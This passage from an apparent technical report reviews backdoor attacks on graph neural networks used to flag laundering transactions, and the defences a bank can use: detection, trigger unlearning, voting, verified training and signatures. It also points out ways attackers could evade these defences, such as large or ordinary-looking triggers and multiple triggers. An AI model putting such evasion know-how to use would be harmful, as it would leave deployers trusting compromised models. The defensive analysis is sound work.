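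| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | Statistical closeness |

The signature result applies to a hosted GNN, because it covers any classifier and the host can run the signature checker alongside the GNN. The graphs must have room for a signature, for instance in the transaction amounts. If the bank receives the model and insists on a fixed GNN structure, the supplier would have to build the checker out of ordinary GNN layers, and the theorem doesn't show that this is possible.

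None of the white-box results covers an ordinary GNN. A brief search of arXiv found no proof specific to graph models, although this is only weak evidence that none exists.

The biggest obstacle to applying these proofs to GNNs is the random first layer. The 2022 white-box proofs and Bogdanov and colleagues' proof all rely on first-layer weights that come from a known distribution and stay fixed, whereas GNN training normally adjusts every layer. Bogdanov and colleagues' proof also requires the first layer to output substantially fewer numbers than it receives. If the bank's nodes have only an amount and a date, the first layer would probably output more numbers than it receives. Even with Pubmed's $n = 500$ features per node and a first layer that outputs $m = 64$ numbers, $\sqrt{m/n}$ would be 0.36.

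The bi-Lipschitz constraint is another problem. A GNN that adds up neighbours' values gets the same total from 1 and 3 as from 2 and 2. Anyone can therefore find different inputs with the same output, so the secret vector may give no advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues note that ordinary classifiers also break this constraint, because their last layer reduces many numbers to a few classes. Their result therefore fits a pre-trained encoder better than a finished classifier.

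Graphs better meet the requirement for whole-number inputs, since an edge is either present or absent and amounts can be expressed in cents. But adding $z$ changes every input by one, and a launderer cannot change other people's transactions.

The Fourier, ReLU and Bogdanov constructions leave the model's structure unchanged, so checking the structure would not reveal them. If someone found a similar construction for GNNs, the bank's check on the returned structure would not detect it either.

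A threat model for a hosted GNN can therefore cite the signature result as proof that testing outputs may not be enough to detect a backdoor. If the bank can inspect the GNN, the threat model should describe white-box undetectability as an open question. It should not treat an attack as proven undetectable just because the attack evades a few known defences. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) makes this distinction in its review of earlier constructions.

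### Checking the training and the random numbers

A user who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to prevent one. With verified training, the service gives the user a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The user can check this proof without repeating the training.

This is not enough if the service chooses the random numbers, since the Fourier backdoor needs no other tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The user can supply the random numbers, the service can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest.

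Producing the proof takes the service much more work than training alone. The proof method also suits only users who already know what they want the service to run. The bank could use it when renting computing power to train on its own records. But if the bank relies on the supplier to choose the data and the training method, a proof that the supplier followed its own plan would not rule out a backdoor in that plan.

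### Adding noise to the inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose running the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and averaging the answers. If the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged model $\tilde f$ satisfies

$$|\tilde f(x) - \tilde f(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

With $\sigma = 20$, a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 1 can change the averaged output by at most 0.19. For a trigger that moves it by 10, the limit is 1.92, almost the full range of 2, so the guarantee is nearly useless.

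The user therefore needs to know how large a change the trigger makes. A supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Adding more noise makes the model less accurate on clean inputs, which is a serious problem for small graphs. A three-node trigger makes up about a quarter of an average graph in Zhang and colleagues' Bitcoin data, so noise strong enough to hide it could also hide the evidence of laundering.

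*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a malicious supplier can also make the model give the wrong answer for every input near a chosen one, so the average will be wrong. This is consistent with the earlier guarantee, which ensures that nearby inputs get similar answers but not that the answers are correct.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

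The 2024 paper proposes querying the model at random points across the whole input range instead of near the suspicious input. The user then works out the answer for the suspicious input from the model's answers at those points. This requires the model to be accurate on most of them, which the user can check with an ordinary accuracy test.

Suppose the correct answer follows a straight line, $2x + 1$, but a backdoor makes the model return 0 at $x = 10$, where the answer should be 21. The user asks for the answers at 3 and 6, gets 7 and 13, and extends the line through them to get 21 at $x = 10$. Repeating this with other random pairs and taking the median protects against the occasional pair that includes a wrong answer.

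With many inputs, the method picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input. Each point, taken on its own, has the same distribution as an ordinary input, so the supplier cannot make most of the queries return corrupted answers. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs $n$, and the method needs no labelled data, but small errors in the model's answers can grow by a factor of about $n$.

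The paper proves similar results for labels that follow a polynomial and for some rules on yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. All the methods need only the model's outputs, so they could in principle work on a hosted model. They assume that the true labels are close to one of these simple rules and that the inputs follow a suitable known distribution, but they make no security assumption about the supplied model.

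These proofs do not show that transaction graphs meet either condition. If a linear rule on a few dozen features separated licit graphs from illicit ones, the bank could probably learn it from its own 220 labelled graphs and would not need the supplier's model.

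## Checks and protections open to the user

The defences in the previous section come with proofs, but few of them fit transaction graphs. Researchers test most other defences empirically, by planting a known backdoor, applying the defence and measuring how far the attack success rate falls. Some of these defences need the training graphs, others need the model's weights, and a few need only the model's outputs.

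### Finding altered graphs in the training data

A bank that buys labelled graphs and trains its own GNN can search those graphs for triggers. The usual method is to train a model on all the data, including any altered graphs, and then identify which part of each graph the model relied on. GNNExplainer does this by looking for a small subgraph that preserves the model's prediction. In an altered graph, that subgraph should contain the trigger.

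Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, found that in practice the subgraph the tool returns often contains only part of the trigger. In one example the tool kept all six of the trigger's edges, but in another it kept the trigger's nodes and dropped most of the edges. They therefore combine seven measures calculated from the tool's output, including the model's confidence when given only the subgraph and how closely connected the subgraph's nodes are.

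A third measure, the explainability score, compares the model's predictions with and without the subgraph. Let $S$ be the subgraph, $G \setminus S$ the rest of the graph, and $d$ the distance between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label. The score is

$$\text{ES} = \big|d(G) - d(G \setminus S)\big| - \big|d(G) - d(S)\big|.$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that $d$ is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the recorded label. For an altered graph labelled licit, $d$ might be 0.05 for the whole graph, 0.90 without the subgraph and 0.07 for the subgraph alone. The score is (0.90 − 0.05) − (0.07 − 0.05) = 0.83. In a clean graph the evidence is usually more spread out, so the same three distances might be 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30, and the score would be (0.35 − 0.20) − (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.05.

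The method needs the training graphs and some other graphs known to be clean. Downer and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of altered graphs found with the share of flagged graphs that are altered. Accuracy would be misleading because, if 5% of the graphs are altered, a detector that flags nothing is right 95% of the time. Their best F1 scores were 0.911 for random triggers, 0.884 for random triggers with unchanged labels and 0.846 for triggers built from common small patterns.

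An F1 score of 0.91 on Zhang and colleagues' Bitcoin training set, where 22 of the 438 graphs were altered, could mean finding 20 of the 22 and wrongly flagging two clean ones. The score does not show whether the two missed graphs are enough to plant a backdoor. That depends on the attack, so the bank should retrain without the flagged graphs and still treat the new model with some suspicion.

Downer and colleagues also trained a trigger generator to evade their own measures, and their defence still reached an F1 score of up to 0.859. This is better evidence than tests on older attacks alone. But they designed both the defence and the attack, and someone else might find a stronger attack.

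*DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) looks for the smallest change to a single node's surroundings that flips its predicted label. If a trigger causes the label, removing it should restore the original prediction. A node can have several such explanations for its label, so a further step picks the one that best matches a trigger and deletes it from the data. The trigger does not have to look unusual, which is an advantage over methods that search for outliers. The paper reports that the attack success rate fell to 5% and accuracy fell by no more than 3.5%.

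Their attacker changes labels, and the method may work less well when the labels stay the same. In the toy model from earlier, which gives a graph the score $ax + bz$, a relabelled illicit graph with the trigger scores $b - a$. Removing the trigger leaves $-a$, so the label flips. A correctly labelled licit graph with the trigger scores $a + b$. Removing the trigger leaves $a$, which is still positive, so the label doesn't flip and the check doesn't detect the trigger.

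A bank that receives only a finished model cannot use either method to clean the data, because it does not have the graphs the model learned from. It could ask for them, but a dishonest supplier could hand over a clean dataset after training on a different one. If the bank sends its own records to a cloud trainer, it still has the originals, but searching them would not reveal the tampering, because a dishonest trainer would have altered only its own copy.

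### Looking for a class that is too easy to reach

A bank that has the weights can examine the model itself. Neural Cleanse, a method developed for image classifiers, is based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign inputs from other classes to that class. If one class requires a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor that targets that class.

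Xi and colleagues adapted this to graphs to see whether it would detect GTA, their attack on pre-trained encoders. They replace a subgraph $g$ of each graph with a candidate trigger $g_t$ of the same size. The cost is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of node features, where the features also describe the connections. If two nodes have features (3, 0) and (1, 2), and the trigger changes them to (3, 1) and (0, 2), the cost is 2. For a class $y$, the search looks for

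$$\min_{g_t} \sum_{G \notin y}\; \min_{g \subset G}\; \lVert X_{g_t} - X_g \rVert_1$$

under the condition that the model assigns every altered graph to $y$. Here $X$ stands for the features of all the nodes in the subgraph, and the sum covers clean graphs from the other classes.

They tested this on the encoder pre-trained on ChEMBL and adapted to the Toxicant molecules, using 100 graphs from each of the two classes. They ran the search on an untampered model, a model with GTA, and two models whose attackers used the same trigger for every graph. The search had three versions, which differed in how much the candidate trigger could vary from graph to graph.

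They then compared the costs for the two classes with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The null hypothesis, the claim being tested, is that the target class has lower costs, as it would in a model with a backdoor. A small p-value is evidence against this claim, so it suggests that the model is harmless. A large p-value means there is no good evidence against a backdoor, which is a reason for suspicion but not proof.

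| What the search may vary between graphs | Untampered model | First fixed-trigger attack | Second fixed-trigger attack | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 | 0.18 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Features | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Features and connections | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.17 | 0.08 | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |

The models with fixed triggers stood out in all three versions, while the model with GTA looked like the untampered one. Xi and colleagues suggest that GTA's tailored triggers may leave no single shortcut for the search to find. Letting the search tailor its triggers too did not help, probably because tailored changes can easily mislead an untampered model as well.

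The bank would find the test harder to interpret. Even in the untampered model, the target class was harder to reach than the other class. The target class is the smaller one in Toxicant, but the bank's would be the larger one and might be easy to reach even in an untampered model. To judge whether it is easy enough to reach to suggest a backdoor, the bank would need an untampered model for comparison, which it does not have.

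A suspicious result still gives the bank a reason to reject the model or ask questions. But models backdoored with GTA also produced reassuring results, so such a result is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

### Recovering a trigger and unlearning it

The bank can try to remove a backdoor without first deciding whether the model has one. *No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes GCleaner, a method that reconstructs a likely trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. GCleaner works on models that classify whole graphs, and needs the model's weights and a small number of clean graphs.

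GCleaner reconstructs the trigger by relying on a backdoored model's tendency to give similar vectors to all graphs that contain the trigger, however different they were before. GNNExplainer first finds the least important nodes in each clean graph. A small network then generates replacements for these nodes as a candidate trigger, and training adjusts the network until the altered graphs all get similar vectors. Using unimportant nodes makes the search harder, but this is useful because the candidate has to outweigh the nodes that normally decide the label.

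The unlearning step starts by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the clean graphs. This copy, $f_T$, then stays fixed and serves as a reference. If $\tau'$ inserts the reconstructed trigger, the main part of the loss for a clean graph $G$ is

$$\lVert f_b(\tau'(G)) - f_b(G) \rVert_2^2 + \lVert f_b(G) - f_T(G) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $f_b$ and $f_T$ here stand for the scores that the models give to each class. The first term trains the model to give the same scores with and without the trigger. The second keeps its answers on clean graphs close to those of the reference copy. A further term compares which nodes the model relies on, layer by layer, when the trigger is present and when it is absent.

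In the toy model, ordinary fine-tuning on clean graphs leaves $b$, the trigger's weight, unchanged. Unlearning also trains on graphs with $z = 1$ and requires $ax + b$ to equal $ax$, which forces $b$ to zero. This works only if the reconstructed trigger activates the same weight as the real one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested GCleaner on four datasets against four attacks, and the attack success rate fell below 7% in all 16 cases. The table shows the results for GTA. Pruning here means removing connections between nodes with dissimilar features, and smoothing means voting over randomly altered copies of the graph.

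| Dataset | Success, no defence | Success, pruning | Success, smoothing | Success, GCleaner | Accuracy before and after GCleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 91.2% | 35.6% | 35.2% | 3.4% | 69.6% → 68.1% |
| COLLAB | 83.1% | 35.2% | 45.4% | 2.0% | 78.7% → 77.1% |
| AIDS | 99.0% | 97.2% | 79.6% | 2.0% | 97.3% → 94.6% |
| Fingerprint | 100% | 37.7% | 67.1% | 6.9% | 61.5% → 61.0% |

The Bitcoin results are the least convincing, although they look the most relevant to the bank. The paper's link for this dataset leads to a page named for Bitcoin prices, so it is unclear whether the graphs resemble transaction graphs. About 72% of the graphs belong to the larger class, so a model that always predicted that class would be more accurate than any of the models tested. It would also never predict the attacker's target class, the smaller one. An attack success rate near zero could therefore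 mean that the model had become more biased towards the larger class, not that the backdoor had been removed.

The AIDS dataset is a better test because the target class makes up 80% of its graphs and the cleaned model is still about 95% accurate. A model that had merely become biased could not easily achieve that accuracy with an attack success rate of 2%.

By default, GCleaner used clean graphs equal to 3% of the dataset, or about 60 graphs for AIDS. With 1%, or about 20 graphs for AIDS, attack success stayed below 10% on all four datasets. The bank's 220 labelled graphs would be plenty by this standard. When the defender had no graphs from the task and used a different public dataset instead, attack success on AIDS was 9–13% and accuracy was 88–93%. The substitute dataset must have the same number of features per node, and a match for a bank's records might be hard to find.

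Other experiments show that the search can easily find a trigger that fools the model but isn't the attacker's. When the search placed candidate triggers at random instead of on unimportant nodes, they still made the model choose the target class 82–100% of the time. But after the model unlearned them, the real attack still succeeded 15–31% of the time, compared with 2–7% when the candidates were on unimportant nodes.

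This limitation is serious in practice because the bank cannot measure the attack success rate without the real trigger. After cleaning the model, the bank can check its accuracy and confirm that the reconstructed trigger no longer works, but the model could pass both checks while the real trigger still works. The problem is worse for the signature backdoor from the previous section, because nobody can feasibly construct its trigger without the key.

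Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about GCleaner and trains the model to give triggered graphs dissimilar vectors. On AIDS, the only dataset they used for this test, the attacker could not make the vectors dissimilar while keeping both the attack success rate and the accuracy high. They argue that the two aims conflict because triggered graphs need vectors close to those of the target class.

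The argument is weaker than it sounds because a classifier can assign several separate groups of vectors to the same class. An attacker might therefore spread the triggered graphs among a few groups and still get the intended label. An attacker might also plant several triggers in one model, as Khan and colleagues' attack does, and GCleaner might find one and leave the rest. The test included neither approach.

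Fine-pruning, which deletes some of the model's weights and fine-tunes the rest, is a simpler way to use the same resources. *Defense-as-a-Service* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared it with other defences on six datasets. Against the GTA attack on a graph convolutional network, it left an attack success rate of 15–36% and reduced accuracy by 7–14 percentage points. Accuracy losses that large could make the model fail the bank's acceptance test, so GCleaner looks like the better choice for a bank that has the weights.

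### Voting on parts of a graph

If the bank can see only the model's answers, it can change the graphs it submits. For example, it can extract several pieces from each graph, have the model label each piece, and use the most common label. If the trigger is small, most pieces will contain little or none of it.

Suppose an illicit graph has 20 nodes, three of which form the trigger, and the bank takes five random pieces of four nodes each. The backdoor works on a piece only if it contains at least two trigger nodes. If one piece does, the model might label that piece licit and the other four illicit, so the vote is 4–1 for the correct label. The table also gives the probabilities for larger triggers, assuming that the model labels all other pieces correctly.

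| Trigger nodes, out of 20 | Chance that one piece activates the backdoor | Chance that the vote comes out as "licit" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 34% | 22% |
| 10 | 71% | 85% |

Voting across pieces of the graph protects well against a small trigger, but once most pieces activate the backdoor, it makes the attack more likely to succeed.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues' own defence, GraphProt, uses this idea. It divides the nodes into two clusters twice, once by their connections and once by their features. It deletes the nodes that fall into the smaller cluster both times, assuming that a trigger is small and differs from its surroundings. It then takes five pieces of the remaining graph, each with about a fifth of the nodes, and combines the model's predictions for them by vote. One version picks the nodes at random, another spreads them across the graph, and a third also hides a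 fifth of the features.

The table shows the version that spreads the nodes across the graph. The attack was GTA with five-node triggers, and the model was a graph convolutional network.

| Dataset | Untampered model, trigger present | Backdoored model | Backdoored model with GraphProt | Accuracy without and with GraphProt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16.5% | 99.8% | 16.2% | 91.7% → 90.5% |
| ENZYMES | 20.4% | 97.1% | 14.3% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
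| DHFR | 15.3% | 100% | 17.6% | 71.0% → 70.3% |
| NCI1 | 9.4% | 99.5% | 15.2% | 65.3% → 64.8% |
| PROTEINS | 21.4% | 74.4% | 11.2% | 71.1% → 67.7% |
| COLLAB | 10.3% | 94.4% | 17.4% | 67.9% → 64.7% |

GraphProt reduced the attack success rate to roughly the rate at which the same triggers mislead an untampered model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues report that, across all their tests, it reduced attack success by 86% on average and accuracy by 3.5%. A defence based on Downer and colleagues' measures, which needs access to the model's internals, left attack success rates of 17–32% in the tests shown in the table and reduced accuracy more than GraphProt did.

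The first column of figures also gives the baseline missing from Xi and colleagues' main results. GTA's triggers misled untampered models 9–21% of the time and backdoored ones 74–100% of the time. In these tests, at least, tampering accounts for most of the triggers' success.

GraphProt worked less well as the trigger grew. AIDS graphs have about 16 nodes on average, and the attack success rate rose quickly when the trigger reached about eight nodes. A launderer whose graph consists mostly of their own transfers could make a trigger that large, and could build it from ordinary-looking transfers so that the clustering step would not remove it. None of the three attacks tested was designed with GraphProt in mind, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who expects it.

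GraphProt may also work less well on small graphs. A fifth of an average graph in Zhang and colleagues' Bitcoin data is only two transactions, which may give the model very little evidence of whether money is illicit. The bank can check whether accuracy is still acceptable by running GraphProt on its 220 labelled graphs. It should also plan for five queries per graph, so if the platform allows 10,000 queries a day, the bank could classify only 2,000 graphs.

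Yang, Zhou and colleagues imagine a specialist company running the defence for the model's owner. That would add another party to the threat model, since the company would see every graph and could change every answer. The bank could avoid this by running GraphProt itself, which needs no secret information about the model.

### Randomized subsampling and its guarantee

Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested randomized subsampling, a voting method that comes with a guarantee. It lists every pair of nodes in a graph and whether an edge joins them. It then keeps a random 10% of the entries and removes the edges between all other pairs. The model labels 100 such copies, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

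The guarantee comes from counting the pairs that a trigger can affect. Let $s$ be the number of node pairs in the graph, $z$ the number kept in each copy, and $R$ the number of pairs the trigger can change. If the winning label would get a share $p$ of the votes over all possible copies, no trigger of that size can change the result as long as

$$\frac{\binom{s-R}{z}}{\binom{s}{z}} > 1.5 - p.$$

The left-hand side is the chance that a copy contains none of the changed pairs. The trigger can influence only the votes of copies that contain at least one changed pair. Even if all those votes went to the other label, the winning label would keep more than half of the total.

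A graph of 12 transactions has 66 pairs, and a copy keeps seven of them. A three-node trigger can change three pairs, and a copy misses all three about 71% of the time, so $p$ must be above 0.79. Because the method estimates $p$ from 100 copies, the winning label would need at least 92 votes at the 99.9% confidence level that Zhang and colleagues use. A four-node trigger can change six pairs, and a copy misses all six only half the time, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee.

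The guarantee holds for any classifier, including a backdoored one, but covers only changes in connections. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the node features record only how many edges each node has, so the method recalculates them for each copy. The bank's transactions also have amounts and dates, and a trigger that used those could fall outside the guarantee. As with the noise method in the previous section, a stable label can still be wrong.

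On the Twitter dataset, the guarantee never covered triggers as large as 10% of the average graph, or about six nodes, while the attack used 13. Zhang and colleagues write that voting still cut the attack's success rate by 39 percentage points for triggers of 20% of the average graph size, with a two-point loss of accuracy. Their tables show a larger fall, from 82% to 35%, and they do not explain the difference. For triggers of 30% of the average graph size, voting reduced the success rate by less than one point.

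The 39-point reduction also depends on how the model was trained. Zhang and colleagues trained it on graphs with most of their edges removed, so that it would learn to classify such graphs. When they applied the vote to a normally trained model, the attack succeeded 97% of the time, more often than with no defence, and accuracy was only 43%. A bank that queries a hosted model cannot choose how the supplier trains it, so it should not expect the 39-point reduction. The method suits a bank that trains its own GNN on data it does not fully trust.

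GraphProt also queries normally trained models, yet its accuracy barely fell. One likely reason is that several of its datasets have informative node features, such as atom type, which remain when most edges disappear. But accuracy also barely fell on COLLAB, which Zhang and colleagues used with no features except the number of edges, so informative features may not fully explain the result.

Other researchers had less success with subsampling. Xi and colleagues removed random nodes and hid random features before voting. Removing more of this data weakened GTA but also made the model less accurate. Downer and colleagues cite tests of TRAP, an attack that tailors its changes to each graph. TRAP still succeeded on most datasets when the model trained on graphs that kept only 10% of their structure, although accuracy fell considerably.

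### Removing or exposing the trigger in incoming graphs

The bank could also look for the trigger in each graph before classifying it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with software that finds unusually dense groups of nodes, and even gave it the trigger's size. It found the trigger in 13% of the Bitcoin graphs, 5% of the Twitter graphs and 2% of the COLLAB graphs.

Deleting the edges of every dense group the check found did more harm than good. On Bitcoin, the attack success rate fell only from 78% to 71%, while accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, little better than guessing between two equally common classes. Real graphs contain dense groups that have nothing to do with an attack, and an attacker who expects the check can use a sparser trigger.

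STRIP checks a suspicious image by mixing it with several clean ones. If the prediction stays the same in every mixture, the image probably contains a trigger that overrides everything else. Xi and colleagues point out that this is hard to apply to graphs because there is no obvious way to mix them. The bank could join two transaction graphs with an extra edge, but the result might be unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case strange predictions would be weak evidence of a trigger.

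### File signatures and provenance records

The bank can compare hashes to check whether someone replaced the model on its way to the bank, which none of the measures so far reveals. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one weight produces a different string. If the developer publishes the hash of the original file, the bank can calculate the hash of its own copy and check that the two hashes match.

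The published hash has to come from somewhere the attacker can't alter. If it appears on the same page as the download, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature on the hash solves this problem if the bank has a reliable copy of the developer's public key, which it can get once and use for every later version.

A signature would have exposed the altered model in the Hugging Face exercise described earlier. It works against an intruder or a dishonest platform employee who does not have the developer's key. It requires no clean data or knowledge of the trigger, so it works just as well against a backdoor that nobody could detect by examining the model.

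A developer's signature on a model does not show that the developer is honest, and even an honest developer can unknowingly train on poisoned data and sign a backdoored model.

Provenance records list the datasets, the code and any pre-trained encoder used to build the model, and who carried out each step. If someone later finds a backdoor in a public encoder, the bank can use the records to check whether its own model was built on it. The bank can also see which companies labelled the data and so could have tampered with it.

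These records are still the supplier's own account, and a developer who relabelled 22 graphs would be unlikely to record it. The bank can trust a record more if an independent party, such as the company that provided the data, signed it, or if the bank can repeat the recorded step and get the same result. A mathematical proof of training, as described in the previous section, would let the bank verify the training step, but only that step, without trusting the supplier.

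With a hosted model, the bank has no file to check. The closest substitute is to keep a private set of graphs, record the model's answers and resubmit the graphs from time to time. If the model normally gives the same answer to the same graph, a different answer shows that something has changed, and the bank can ask the platform what it changed. Unchanged answers are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a new backdoor would leave most answers the same.

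### Measures for each supply arrangement

The table lists the measures that fit each way of obtaining a model, with a separate row for a bank that adds its own classifier to a downloaded encoder. "Weight-based measures" are GCleaner, fine-pruning, and the search for a class that the model can be made to predict with unusually small changes to the input. The tests above support GCleaner most strongly, but only for models that classify whole graphs.

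| Arrangement | Measures the bank can use | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party data | Explanation-based detection of altered graphs; training with randomized subsampling; weight-based measures; GraphProt | Altered graphs that detection misses; large triggers |
| Third-party training | A check of the returned structure; weight-based measures; GraphProt | Tailored triggers that the search for a cheap class misses; a trigger that GCleaner fails to reconstruct |
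| Downloaded model | Signature and provenance checks; weight-based measures; GraphProt | A backdoor that a dishonest developer signed and that survives cleaning |
| Downloaded encoder with the bank's own classifier | The same as for a downloaded model, plus detection of altered graphs in any data the bank buys for the classifier | The same, plus triggers that work on an unaltered encoder |
| Hosted model | GraphProt; repeated tests on a private set of graphs | Large or ordinary-looking triggers; a host that returns false answers |
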